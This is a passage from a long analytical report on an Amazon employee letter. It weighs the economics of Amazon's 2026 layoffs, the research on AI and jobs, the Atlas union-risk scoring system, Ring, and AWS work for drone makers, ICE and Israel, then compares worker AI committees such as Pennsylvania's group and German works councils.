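- each job cost Amazon $250,000 a year, including salary, shares, benefits and payroll taxes

The second assumption is a guess, because Amazon does not publish what its average corporate employee costs. On these assumptions, the company saves $7.5 billion a year, or 3.4% of the $220 billion it plans to invest in 2026. At $150,000 per job, the share would be 2%, and at $350,000 it would be almost 5%.

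Severance reduces the first year's saving. GeekWire puts the estimated severance cost of the October round at $1.8 billion, or about $129,000 per job. At that rate, severance for both rounds would cost $3.9 billion, or about half of the first year's saving.

So the layoffs can't have paid for more than a small part of the data centers. They can do more for Amazon's reported profit, because wages reduce profit in the year the company pays them, while the cost of a data center reduces profit gradually over the years it is in use. If Amazon's new assets last ten years on average, $220 billion of investment lowers annual profit by $22 billion, and saving $7.5 billion on wages would offset about a third of that. Chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings, so the reduction in profit could well be larger. Each further year of investment also adds to it.

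Amazon's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was $28.1 billion, according to Instantnewsbellaire's *Fewer than 1,000 Amazon workers could lose their jobs as layoffs continue* (2026). A saving of $7.5 billion a year is about $1.9 billion a quarter, or 7% of that income. This is enough to interest investors, but Amazon could have kept the 30,000 people and still made a large profit.

The AGI cuts in July, which affected AI specialists, also complicate the idea that Amazon was moving money from ordinary staff to AI. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) says that Amazon cut jobs in the unit that builds its own large AI models, while calling those models one of the most important things it works on.

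### What AI has done to jobs elsewhere

Research on the wider economy has found small effects overall and larger ones in a few occupations. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) summarises an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries, published on 1 December 2026. Among firms that use AI, 39% had added staff in the past year and 11% had cut staff, compared with 12% of firms that don't use AI.

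Among firms using AI that cut staff, only 9% said AI had been an important factor, and another 24% called it a minor one. Since 11% of firms using AI cut staff, fewer than 4% of all firms using AI reported cuts in which it played a part. The survey counts firms rather than jobs, so 30,000 cuts at Amazon would count the same as three at a small company. Firms that adopt AI may also have already been growing faster, which could hide some job losses.

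Infobae also reports on a September study by Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs, who compared occupations in the United States, Canada and France. Employment grew about 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year for every 10% of an occupation that was exposed to AI, so an occupation that was half exposed would grow about half a percentage point more slowly a year. That is hard to notice in one year but adds up over a decade. Call centres have fared much worse. In the United States, their employment is 39% below its earlier trend.

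Young workers seem to be most at risk. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by almost 4% in a year, according to Vesti.bg's *Шеф в Amazon*. The researchers studied a sample of American employers and said their data could not establish whether AI was the cause. In the OECD survey, 47% of the employers who attributed their cuts at least partly to AI said inexperienced staff had been affected more, while 9% said the opposite. IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026) reports that Goldman has also found weaker hiring in software publishing and advertising, with particular pressure on junior staff. The bank expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers over ten years, many of whom would find other jobs.

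Amazon employs many people in these fields, so the small average effect across the economy is a poor guide to what happened there. But its large rounds of job cuts don't closely match the research, because they eliminated existing jobs, including senior ones, while the research mainly shows companies hiring fewer beginners.

Garman, the head of AWS, has argued against replacing beginners. Before the company's annual cloud conference in December 2026, he said that firms that stop hiring junior staff "will have no new ideas", according to El Espectador's *Jefe de la nube de Amazon rechaza sustituir a nuevos empleados*. He told the same interviewer that not everyone would make the transition to working with AI. Vesti.bg reports that he counts some of AWS's newest recruits among its most productive employees. Figures comparing AWS's graduate hiring in 2026 with earlier years would make his view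 more reassuring.

### Counting layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 announced American layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) explains that the count includes these cuts whether or not they all took place. The count therefore depends on what companies announce and the reasons they choose to give.

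If Goldman went by Galetti's October memo and counted all 30,000 of Amazon's cuts, they would make up about a seventh of the total, though some of those jobs were outside the United States. It would count none of them if it went by what Jassy said two days later.

Companies can have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Plumb told the Daily Herald that a company could have been "bloated in the first place", cut staff and credited AI, which sounds better to investors than admitting it hired too many people. Expedia, for example, linked its changes to AI, but the 162 technology workers it cut in Seattle included machine-learning scientists.

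Other companies may play down AI's role in job cuts, since a firm that wants its staff to adopt AI has little reason to tell them that AI is eliminating their jobs. Amazon also has a motive to claim savings from AI, because it sells AI to other businesses, so its denials don't simply follow from its commercial interests. But it made them soon after announcing layoffs, when it also had to consider its remaining employees. AECJ said the January cuts had damaged morale and quoted anonymous staff who no longer saw a long-term future at Amazon.

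The monthly figures are another reason for caution. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and tracks announced cuts, attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's usefulness did not change that sharply between October and November. A few large announcements can produce swings like these, and so can a change in the reasons employers prefer to give.

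Counts of this kind also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. A company has no layoff to announce when it gives a departed employee's work to an AI agent, or when a growing team decides it can manage without the graduates it would once have hired. These losses mostly affect people who never got the job, and they would fit the Stanford figures for young workers.

### Robots and the warehouse jobs that Amazon may not create

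Avoided hiring could have its largest effect in Amazon's warehouses. Chain Store Age, a retail trade publication, relays reports that Amazon planned to replace 600,000 workers with robots and to avoid hiring 160,000 people by 2027. Amazon has publicly denied the reports.

Suppose a warehouse with 1,000 workers gets 30% more orders and would normally need 1,300 workers. If new robots let the original 1,000 handle the extra orders, the company avoids 300 hires without dismissing anyone. If Amazon avoided 160,000 hires this way, that number would equal more than three-quarters of Goldman's count, even though the count would include none of those jobs.

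Amazon is still hiring heavily. It took on 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season, as it had in each of the two previous years, and said in its third-quarter results that it planned to hire more than 300,000 for its American operations in the 2026 season. These figures make it unlikely that robots will soon replace nearly all warehouse workers. They don't disprove the reported plan, because many of the jobs are temporary and Amazon might have needed even more people without the robots. To tell whether Amazon is carrying out the plan, outsiders would need to know how many permanent warehouse workers it employs per million packages shipped, and how that number changes as it adds robots.

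## Amazon's AI in surveillance, defence and deportation

Amazon's part in what the signers call a "militarized surveillance state" includes renting servers to a government department and running its own software to forecast which warehouses will unionise. It has far more control over the warehouse software, because it decides what that software measures, while cloud customers decide what to run on the servers they rent.

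### Forecasting union activity in warehouses

The signers wrote that Amazon was "using AI to surveil warehouse workers" but gave no details. Much better evidence appeared in September 2026, when the Canadian union Unifor shared internal Amazon documents with reporters. Amazon had handed over the documents in a dispute before British Columbia's Labour Relations Board about YVR2, a warehouse near Vancouver. The board had certified Unifor there in 2025 after finding that Amazon interfered in the organising drive. Jacobin's *How Amazon Busts Unions, in Its Own Words* (2026) was the first to cover the documents, more than 100 pages of which concern how Amazon trains front-line managers to resist unions.

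The same documents describe Atlas, a model that scores each warehouse for the risk of union activity. According to Truthout's *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions*, Amazon feeds it "hundreds of data points" about a site, including injuries, staff turnover, local minimum wages, indoor temperature and the distance to other workplaces with union activity. Amazon also collects workers' posts on an internal message board, their answers to daily survey questions and people's posts on Reddit. AI picks out common phrases in the comments, and Atlas factors in how many other workers reacted to each one and whether they agreed.

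Managers record organising activity as "employee relations events", each with a severity score. Union card signings, protests and work stoppages count as high severity. Atlas combines all this into a score between 100 and 900, where a lower number means a higher risk. It sorts the warehouses into five tiers, from Tier 5 ("no immediate perceived risk") to Tier 1 ("future activity is imminent").

The documents date from 2024, when 16 warehouses were in Tier 1. *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026) reports that two of the 16 were British, one near Coventry and one in Sutton Coldfield. Amazon considered the threat at four of the 16 high enough to justify sending a "rapid response" team.

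Amazon told Breese that Atlas works only at the level of a site or building, does not track individuals' opinions or union membership, and was meant to find out where workers need more support. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Accused of Using AI to Predict Which Warehouses May Unionise* reports that Amazon has also said it no longer uses Atlas under that name and does not currently deploy it in the UK. That leaves open whether a similar system runs under another name.

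The first part of Amazon's defence fits the evidence, since the scores are for buildings and none of the reporting describes a score for a named worker. But the inputs come from individuals, and Atlas lets managers do a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion". At a small site, that population might be a handful of people.

Amazon's account of the purpose is less convincing. In the documents, Amazon treats union activity itself as the risk, calls higher scores "better" and suggests using the tiers to decide on staffing and "mitigate risks to Amazon labour structure". A system meant only to find unhappy workers would not need to measure how close they were to another union drive. Amazon could still use the data to help staff. At LDJ5, a site on Staten Island, the leading complaints were about bathroom breaks, rest breaks, equipment, managers and temperature, all of which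 Amazon could fix.

Nobody outside Amazon knows how accurate Atlas's predictions are. Coventry is a poor test because workers there had already gone on strike in January 2023 and lost a union recognition vote by just 28 votes in July 2024. A manager could have put that warehouse in the top tier without any software. The model would be more valuable to Amazon, and more worrying to a union, if it could identify sites where nobody had started organising.

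So the signers were right about AI surveillance of warehouse workers, although Atlas was in use before the rapid AI rollout they were protesting against. Atlas also differs from the older monitoring of individual work. Garfield Hylton, who works at the Coventry site, told Breese that Amazon logs each product he scans and the seconds between scans. In Mother Jones' *Amazon Powers ICE. Its Workers Aren't Happy* (2026), Matt Multari, a delivery driver in Queens, described an app that sets the order of his stops, prompts him to go faster and gives him a weekly scorecard. Both systems track individuals, and Amazon's denial about Atlas does not cover them.

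### Ring cameras and the police

Amazon owns Ring, which makes doorbell cameras. The police tool that the signers mention is Community Requests, which Ring introduced in 2025 after closing an earlier tool in January 2024. Police post a request for footage from a certain area and time, and camera owners choose whether to send any. The tool makes it easier for police to ask many households at once, but it does not give them a live view through the cameras.

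Police use the tool through other companies' evidence software. Ring first worked with Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers. In October 2025, Ring announced a partnership with Flock Safety, which runs a network of cameras that read number plates. The partnership was controversial because local police had searched Flock's network on behalf of immigration agents.

Ring dropped Flock on 12 February 2026, after a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for lost dogs in footage from neighbourhood cameras. Common Dreams reports that viewers quickly saw that a network able to find a dog could also find a person. Ring said the Flock connection had never gone live and that Flock had received no customer videos. If so, FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Amazon workers rally to cut company ties with ICE* was wrong to describe Flock as having access to Ring data.

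Despite the celebrations, the cancellation left Search Party and Community Requests in place, and Community Requests still worked through Axon. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more concerned about Ring's addition of biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces. Passers-by have no practical way to refuse it, even if the camera's owner has consented.

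### Software for drones

The signers refer to "an autonomous weapons software company" without naming it. The best match is Shield AI, which makes Hivemind, software that lets aircraft and other vehicles carry out missions without a human pilot. In June 2025 Shield AI (2025) announced that it was combining Hivemind with AWS IoT, Amazon's service for managing large numbers of connected devices.

The combined system updates the piloting software across a scattered fleet of drones. Each new version has to reach every drone quickly and without an attacker tampering with it. Shield AI supplies the software that flies the drones, and AWS supplies the means of delivering it. Shield AI says the system is suitable for any industry, but that its current deployments focus on defence.

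Amazon does more here than rent servers to an arms company. AWS says the two companies worked together on the design and demonstrated it, and it cites the growing market for military drones as a reason for the work. But neither company describes AWS as choosing targets or controlling weapons. The signers' word "collaboration" is accurate, but it doesn't imply that Amazon builds autonomous weapons.

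Amazon has since moved further into this business. In June 2026 it launched a product with Anduril, a defence company that makes drones and other autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *AWS, Anduril debut new tactical data center offering* (2026), the product gives military commanders and emergency services computing, storage and AI in places with little or no outside connection. The Pentagon can buy it through its cloud marketplace. ExecutiveBiz reports that Anduril is also working on Project MAVERICK, AWS's mobile platform for testing autonomous systems in the field. MAVERICK goes beyond adapting a general service, because Amazon is building it specifically for autonomous systems.

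The demand that Amazon stop "collaborating with AI companies that specialize in drone warfare" would cover both partnerships. It would also cover defensive uses, such as drones that protect a base, because the signers object to the type of company rather than to particular weapons.

### Cloud services for immigration agencies

Amazon's largest role in the third accusation is renting out computing infrastructure. AWS provides the buildings, servers and basic software, and the customer installs its own programs and data. AECJ said in November 2026 that AWS had "recently earned 64 million dollars" in contracts with ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that polices the border.

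That figure probably comes from two purchases in 2025. Forbes' *ICE And CBP Bought A Record $140 Million In Cloud Services* (2026) reports that ICE bought $25 million of AWS services in September and that CBP bought nearly $39 million, about $64 million in total. "Earned" is slightly wrong if the agencies bought through a reseller, as they usually have, because the reseller keeps part of the money.

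The bigger problem with AECJ's figure is that it is much too low as a measure of the whole business. Federal records show these orders:

| Buyer | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CBP | July 2024 to December 2026 | $205.0 million committed by July 2026, up to $276.8 million in all |
| ICE | August 2024 to September 2025 | $28.0 million |
| ICE | Bought in September 2025 | $25 million |
| Homeland Security headquarters | September 2025 to September 2026 | $27.7 million committed at the start, up to $47.0 million in all |
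| All of Homeland Security | Up to five years from June 2026 | Up to nearly $2.6 billion |

HigherGov's *NNG15SD22B-70B04C24F00000413*, a copy of the federal contract record, lists the CBP order, and its *70CTD022A00000004-70CTD024FC0000017* lists the first ICE order. These two orders and ICE's September purchase total about $258 million, four times AECJ's figure. The total leaves out CBP's $39 million purchase, which may already be counted as part of its larger order.

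Much of this spending began before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. CBP and ICE placed their orders in the summer of 2024, under President Biden, and ICE had been buying cloud hosting under an umbrella agreement since 2022. By March 2025, ICE had committed $60.3 million under that agreement, according to HigherGov. The contracts are therefore weak evidence that Amazon sought out this work to please Trump, but they show that it kept supplying the agencies as deportations expanded, and that it sold them more. ICE's 2024 order started at $9.9 million and nearly tripled.

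The agencies do not publish a list of what they run on AWS. Forbes notes that the purchases were not explicitly for surveillance or enforcement, and that ICE also investigates drug trafficking and child exploitation. But MeriTalk quotes an ICE spokesperson as saying that the "ICE Cloud", a hosting environment the agency set up on commercial providers, "supports all ICE offices". Those offices include the one that arrests and deports people. The signers' claim that Amazon "literally does power mass deportation" is fair if it means that ICE depends partly on Amazon's computers, but misleading if it means that Amazon designed a system for deporting people.

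Some of Amazon's work for Homeland Security is closer to surveillance than to ordinary office computing. HigherGov's *HSHQDC13D00003-70RTAC24FR0000002* records an AWS order, completed at the end of 2024, for the department's Office of Biometric Identity Management. That office keeps fingerprints and facial images that immigration officers and other officials use to identify people. Amazon again supplied the cloud, but the record does not show that it supplied the software that matches the fingerprints and faces.

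### The Homeland Security contract of 2026

In June 2026 the Department of Homeland Security awarded AWS a contract called Cumulus, which could be worth nearly $2.6 billion. FedScoop's *AWS secures $2.6B DHS-wide cloud project* explains that the department had previously left its agencies to arrange their own cloud services. It now wants to buy for all of them together and expects to save at least $142 million in the first year. MeriTalk also reports that Oracle, Google and Microsoft were due to receive their own contracts later.

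The $2.6 billion is the contract's ceiling, and the department pays only for what it orders. The contract runs for one year, with four optional years. It also covers agencies that have little to do with deportation, such as the disaster relief agency and the Coast Guard. Nobody can tell from the contract how much ICE and CBP will spend.

Even so, AWS provides its services directly under Cumulus, according to the award notice on HigherGov, whereas the older orders went through resellers such as Four Points Technology. The contract also covers professional services, so the department can pay Amazon's own staff for technical help. If those staff helped ICE design a system for finding people to deport, Amazon would be doing much more than hosting, but there is no public evidence so far that they have.

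### Palantir

Palantir has a more direct role in deportation. It built ICE's Investigative Case Management system, which brings together records about people under investigation. In 2025 ICE added ImmigrationOS to the same contract. ICE asked in its procurement notice for software that would follow cases "from identification to removal" and track people who self-deport, and it wanted a prototype by late September.

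Amazon's link to this system is hosting. In 2018 MIT Technology Review covered a report, commissioned by three activist organisations, which found that Palantir's case-management system ran on AWS. It concluded that Amazon had played as central a role as Palantir. ICE's 2025 notice includes hosting services but does not name the provider, so ImmigrationOS is likely, but not certain, to run on AWS too.

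Calling Amazon "as central" as Palantir is fair if it means that Palantir's software needs servers to run on. But Palantir decides how to connect the records and what an agent sees, and Amazon would be easier to replace with another cloud company than Palantir would be with another software company. ICE's AWS orders would not include hosting that Palantir buys for its own products, so Amazon's total income from immigration enforcement may be higher than it appears from federal records.

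According to the same coverage, Amazon had also tried to sell ICE its facial recognition software, Rekognition. If ICE had bought it, Amazon would have supplied a surveillance tool as well as the computers.

### Israel

Amazon also provides cloud services to Israel's government under Project Nimbus, a contract it and Google won in 2021. FOX 13 Seattle reports that former Amazon engineer Ahmed Shahrour, speaking at a Seattle rally, called it a $1.2 billion project "between Amazon and the Israeli military". The $1.2 billion is the reported value for both companies combined, and Amazon's share is not public. The customer is the whole Israeli state, including its defence establishment.

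The signers make the more specific claim that Amazon is "helping surveil civilians in Gaza". The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli military intelligence stored large amounts of surveillance data about Gaza's population on AWS. If that is right, Amazon helped by providing storage at a scale the army would have struggled to build, while the army collected the data and chose how to use it. This evidence is stronger than the evidence about ICE because it connects AWS to a particular use, not only to a customer.

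Amazon fired Shahrour in October 2025 over internal Slack posts that criticised the company's ties to Israel, according to GeekWire. He later helped lead a protest outside Amazon's headquarters.

### What Amazon forbids

AWS has two policies that could limit these uses. Its general acceptable-use policy, in the version that applied when the signers wrote, prohibits customers from using AWS for illegal activity, for violating other people's rights, or for encouraging violence or other serious harm. Its responsible-AI policy prohibits them from using AWS's AI services to track or identify people unlawfully, to harm particular individuals or groups, or to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control.

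Most of what the signers object to probably falls outside these rules. Deportation is lawful in the United States when the government follows the required procedures, so a ban on unlawful tracking does not stop ICE from tracking people lawfully. The weapons rule allows an AI system to help kill people if a human authorises it. The rule also covers only AWS's own AI services, so it may not apply to Shield AI's software, because AWS's device-management service only delivers the updates.

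Amazon's rules for AWS customers could matter more if a court found a government programme illegal, or if a customer used AWS to violate human rights under international law. Amazon would then have to decide whether to enforce its rules against a government. It may have given up some of that choice with Israel. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus contract prevents Amazon and Google from cutting off Israel's access, even if Israel's use breaks their usual terms.

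### Whether a cloud provider answers for its customers' use

Amazon has a reasonable case for not judging everything its customers do. Companies and governments trust AWS with medical records, payroll and state secrets partly because Amazon does not look through them. To check whether ICE was using a database for a drug investigation or a deportation, Amazon would have to inspect data it normally promises to leave alone. ICE also answers to Congress and the courts, and many people would dislike a private company deciding which lawful policies an elected government may carry out. The signers fear that a few technology companies are gaining too much power, and a veto over government computing would give Amazon much more of it.

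But Amazon can know what a customer does without reading its files. ICE's work is public, and the signers want Amazon to decide whether to sell to it at all. Amazon has made that kind of decision before. In 2020 it stopped police from using Rekognition, and in January 2021 it removed the social network Parler from AWS because of violent posts. Microsoft went further in 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. Given its own past decisions, Amazon can't easily argue that a cloud company should never restrict who uses its services.

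If Amazon refused to work with ICE, the agency would probably move its systems to another provider and carry on, since Homeland Security is already arranging contracts with three other large ones. The move could take years and cost a lot, because moving a large system often means rewriting parts of it. A refusal would therefore be more likely to delay enforcement than to end it, and it could disrupt work against child exploitation. People who care mainly about consequences may see little point in refusing, while those who think it wrong to take part in deportations will want Amazon to stop even if another provider, such as Google, takes over.

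The money is a weak reason for Amazon to stay. If Homeland Security spent the full $2.6 billion evenly over five years, it would pay about $520 million a year, while Amazon made $28.1 billion in operating income in one quarter of 2026. Amazon would worry more that its other government customers might not trust a supplier that had dropped one department over that department's policies.

The case for holding Amazon responsible gets stronger as its work becomes more specific to a harmful use. It is weakest for general storage at Homeland Security headquarters, because Amazon may not know what the department stores. It is stronger for a drone system that AWS helped to design, and strongest for Atlas and Ring, because no customer is responsible for their design. Amazon could meet much of the signers' demand by refusing custom work for deportation and surveillance while continuing to host ordinary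 government systems. It would still be "supporting a mass deportation machine" as AECJ's campaigners use the phrase.

### Lobbying and the $1 billion discount

The signers' claim that Amazon lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation is well supported. The House of Representatives put such a ban in its budget bill in May 2025. The Financial Times reported the next month that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. This reporting does not show how hard Amazon pushed compared with the others.

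The attempt had failed by the time the signers wrote, as the Senate had voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban from the bill. Trump then tried other ways to discourage state rules. His AI Action Plan, published that month, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding money, which is the financial pressure the signers mention. In December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

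Companies that support a ban argue that fifty different sets of rules are expensive to follow and that Congress should write a single set. But in 2025 Congress had not done so, and the ban would have removed state rules without replacing them. It could also have affected Amazon as an employer, because a broad ban on regulating automated systems might have blocked laws like those AECJ now praises California for passing, which protect workers from surveillance by their bosses.

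The $1 billion "coupon" is also real, though the signers make it sound more unusual than it was. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced that AWS would provide up to $1 billion in credits and other savings through the end of 2028. Agencies get the savings only if they use AWS, so the discount also helps Amazon win customers, who may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out.

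Other technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made similar offers to the same agency that summer, so the discount is less likely to have been a special favour to Trump than an attempt to compete for a very large customer. Pleasing the administration could still have been a welcome side effect.

### The rally, the petition and the contracts

On 13 February 2026, the day after Ring ended its partnership with Flock, protesters gathered outside Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. They wanted Amazon to stop hosting ICE and CBP and to end its partnership with Palantir. They had also demanded that Ring leave Flock, a demand that organiser Emily Johnston said Amazon had, in effect, "already met".

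Eliza Pan, a co-founder of AECJ, told the crowd that Ring's decision was "a big victory for every single person here", according to Common Dreams. Public anger over the Super Bowl advertisement, which millions of people had seen, is a much more likely cause of the decision than a planned local protest, though Pan may have been right that Amazon knew about the rally.

NationofChange's *Seattle protesters confront Amazon over ICE contracts and surveillance ties* (2026) reports that organisers put the turnout at 200 to 250, while others described it as dozens. Even the higher figure is weak evidence of opinion inside Amazon, because immigrant-rights, climate and political groups organised the rally together with AECJ. On 1 May about a hundred warehouse workers, drivers and software engineers marched on an Amazon office in New York over similar complaints. Mother Jones describes unionised warehouse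 workers and non-union engineers protesting there side by side, an alliance that AECJ's letter had also tried to build.

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice also has a petition to "get ICE out of Amazon". The letter objects to what customers do with AWS, but the group's campaign page presents immigration enforcement partly as a matter of safety at work, since many Amazon employees are immigrants or come from immigrant families. A warehouse worker with no view on cloud contracts may still worry about being arrested on the way to a shift. In November 2026 the group published no signature count on the page, so outsiders can't compare the petition's support with that of the letter, which 1,235 employees signed, or of a similar petition at Google. More than 900 Google staff had signed that one by early February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE,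 CBP Contracts* (2026).

Amazon still took on more government work. Homeland Security awarded the Cumulus contract four months after the Seattle rally, and Amazon launched its product with Anduril later the same month. Over the year, Amazon gave way on a consumer product that had embarrassed it in front of customers, but not on any of the government contracts the protesters wanted it to end.

In November 2026 a group of labour unions urged governments to stop awarding contracts to Amazon and AWS, according to Common Dreams' *Global Labor Coalition to Governments* (2026). They objected to Amazon's treatment of unions rather than its role in deportation or war. A government that agreed could make respect for workers' rights a condition of its next cloud contract, regardless of what Amazon's own policies allow.

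## What AI working groups of non-managers would do

The signers' second demand is for AI working groups, which would give non-managers a part in decisions that Amazon's managers now make alone about AI use, job cuts and environmental side effects. Some unions and employers have set up bodies with part of this role. Amazon's corporate staff have no union, and US labour law makes it hard for a company to create such a body for them.

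### What the signers leave open

The signers don't specify who would choose a group's members, what Amazon would have to tell them, or what would happen if a group and a director disagreed.

The letter's phrase "significant ownership" could mean a right to comment on a decision, a veto over it or full control of it. Suppose a customer service team of 200 gets a better chatbot and its director wants to cut 50 jobs. With a right to comment, the working group can argue for fewer cuts, but the director can go ahead anyway. With a veto, it can block the cuts until the director offers something better, such as retraining. If Amazon hands over the whole decision, the group must decide how many colleagues to dismiss.

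Amazon could also keep the group out of a layoff decision by saying that the layoff was not "AI-related", as it says of most of its 30,000 job cuts. The group could contest this only if it saw the planning documents and someone other than management made the final decision. Hiring freezes would be even harder to detect, because a manager can leave posts empty.

### What unions have won

Beneath the letter, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice lists precedents that give staff very different amounts of power. The first is a "workers council on AI" in Pennsylvania, which is really a joint body of staff and managers. According to Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*, the state signed a binding side letter with SEIU Local 668, which represents nearly 10,000 state employees. The side letter set up a Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration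 Group.

Pennsylvania's group brings together union-represented staff and managers from one department, Human Services. The Commonwealth's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government* reports that members discussed how AI could help caseworkers, and that the state used their input to improve its benefits system. As the state describes it, the group gives advice but cannot block a tool.

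The wider agreement offers stronger protection than the group does. Miller and Conti-Cook, who advised the union, report in *Bargaining Victory* (2025) that the agreement has no end date and requires human involvement at every step of a process that uses AI. Even so, the union's president, Steve Catanese, did not call the protection "fully guaranteed forever" in an interview for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026).

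AECJ also credits the union National Nurses United with winning oversight committees, and assurances that AI won't replace nurses, at University of Southern California hospitals and at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider. A separate Kaiser agreement, with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, is much better documented because MIT researchers sat in on the talks. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes a national task force with five union and five management members. The task force will hear about planned AI tools, discuss concerns such as the use of AI in hiring and performance reviews, and make recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers will also suggest problems that AI might solve.

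This is a large experiment, since the Alliance represents about 62,000 people, but the task force cannot veto anything. The researchers note that the agreement's preamble sets out shared values without "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails". The Alliance's protection against job losses comes from an older part of its contract.

Hollywood writers and actors won individual rights in 2023, after long strikes. Under the writers' contract, a studio could not require a writer to use AI and had to tell the writer if any material it provided was AI-generated. Actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. For an Amazon engineer whose main complaint is "forcing us to use AI", the writers' right to refuse would be a more direct remedy than a seat on a working group.

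The weakest precedent is in Miami, where a chapter of the American Association of University Professors set up its own AI task force and surveyed faculty and librarians. A group like that doesn't need the employer's permission, but the employer can ignore it.

### German works councils

German law gives staff more power than most of these agreements. Staff in any workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, which is legally separate from a union and must be funded by the employer. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so the rule covers much of the AI used at work.

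If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can delay a tool and win changes to it, but it can't refuse indefinitely. Since 2021 the law has also made it easier for a council to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI.

This right applies to AI tools only if they let the employer monitor staff, though. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did in those accounts.

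Works councils have less power over layoffs. An employer planning major job cuts must inform the council and negotiate with it, but doesn't need its consent. The council can usually insist on a "social plan" that compensates the people affected, and the conciliation committee can impose one. The signers want a say over "how or if" AI-related layoffs happen, but German law gives staff only some say over how.

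| Arrangement | Who takes part | Say over AI tools | Say over job cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's collaboration group | Union-represented staff and managers | Gives advice | None that the state describes |
| Kaiser's national task force | Five union and five management members | Makes recommendations | None of its own; older contract terms cover job security |
| Writers' 2023 contract | Individual writers, with their union's backing | A writer can refuse to use AI | No direct say |
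| German works council | Representatives whom staff elect | Must agree to tools that can monitor staff | Negotiates terms and compensation |

A works council with these powers could have challenged Kirorank, the Amazon dashboard that ranked individual engineers by their use of an AI tool, but it could not have stopped the company from cutting 30,000 jobs.

### Effects on technology, pay and jobs

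Most AI committees are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. In Pennsylvania's best-known result, 175 employees in a pilot reported saving an average of 95 minutes a day with ChatGPT. These savings can't be attributed to the collaboration group, which the state created only as the pilot was ending. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR's trial with programmers showed. More than 3,000 state employees now use generative AI, so the agreement has at least not prevented adoption.

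Older research covers works councils and similar bodies. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) combined a 2016 survey of German workplaces with employment records. Workplaces with a council had less digital technology than otherwise similar ones, though councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020) studied more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and AI-based data analysis. Neither study shows cause and effect, since a large modern factory may be more likely to have both a council and robots.

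A better test comes from a 1991 Finnish law that gave employees a right to representation on the boards of companies with at least 150 workers. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compares companies above and below that size before and after the change. Representation did not make employees less likely to quit. Job security, health and pay improved slightly at most, and productivity rose a little. A 2008 law on shop-floor representation, which is closer to what the signers want, also had limited effects.

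On this evidence, an advisory group at Amazon would probably save few jobs and do little harm to productivity. The studies are a poor guide to the effects of a group that could veto layoffs, because the bodies they cover had no comparable power.

Case studies are more encouraging. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses the example of Deutsche Telekom, a German company, to argue that strong worker rights encourage employers to use AI alongside people's skills instead of replacing them. A single company can show only that this is possible, so the effect may not be typical.

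Job security is also where unions feel least prepared. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* draws on interviews with unions in Ireland, Italy and Pennsylvania. It finds that a union could win a role in governing AI tools even if it couldn't stop them, but might need outside help to design lasting protection against job losses.

### The employer's case

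The Kaiser talks, which included more than 150 hours on AI alone, show why managers resist such bodies. Kochan and colleagues report that managers most often raised the need for speed, since AI changes quickly and competitors are adopting it. Managers also argued that many technology decisions involve confidential or financial information, and that choosing a product takes specialist knowledge. One manager warned that promising to involve workers from the "inception" of every project would lead to endless grievances, because ideas and pilots start in so many places.

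Union members replied that delays came from leaving workers out. They cited tools that Kaiser had bought or introduced before staff could comment, and said that involving staff early would have exposed the design flaws sooner. Managers accepted some of this, and both sides agreed that rushing could lead to costly rework.

The argument about expertise is weak at Amazon, because many of the signers build AI systems for a living. A deadline for each group's response would address much of the concern about speed. Confidentiality is a more serious concern, especially for layoffs, since a leaked plan could unsettle thousands of people before Amazon had decided anything. German works councils handle such information under a legal duty of secrecy, so the problem can be solved, but Amazon would have to trust employees with plans it now shares with very few managers.

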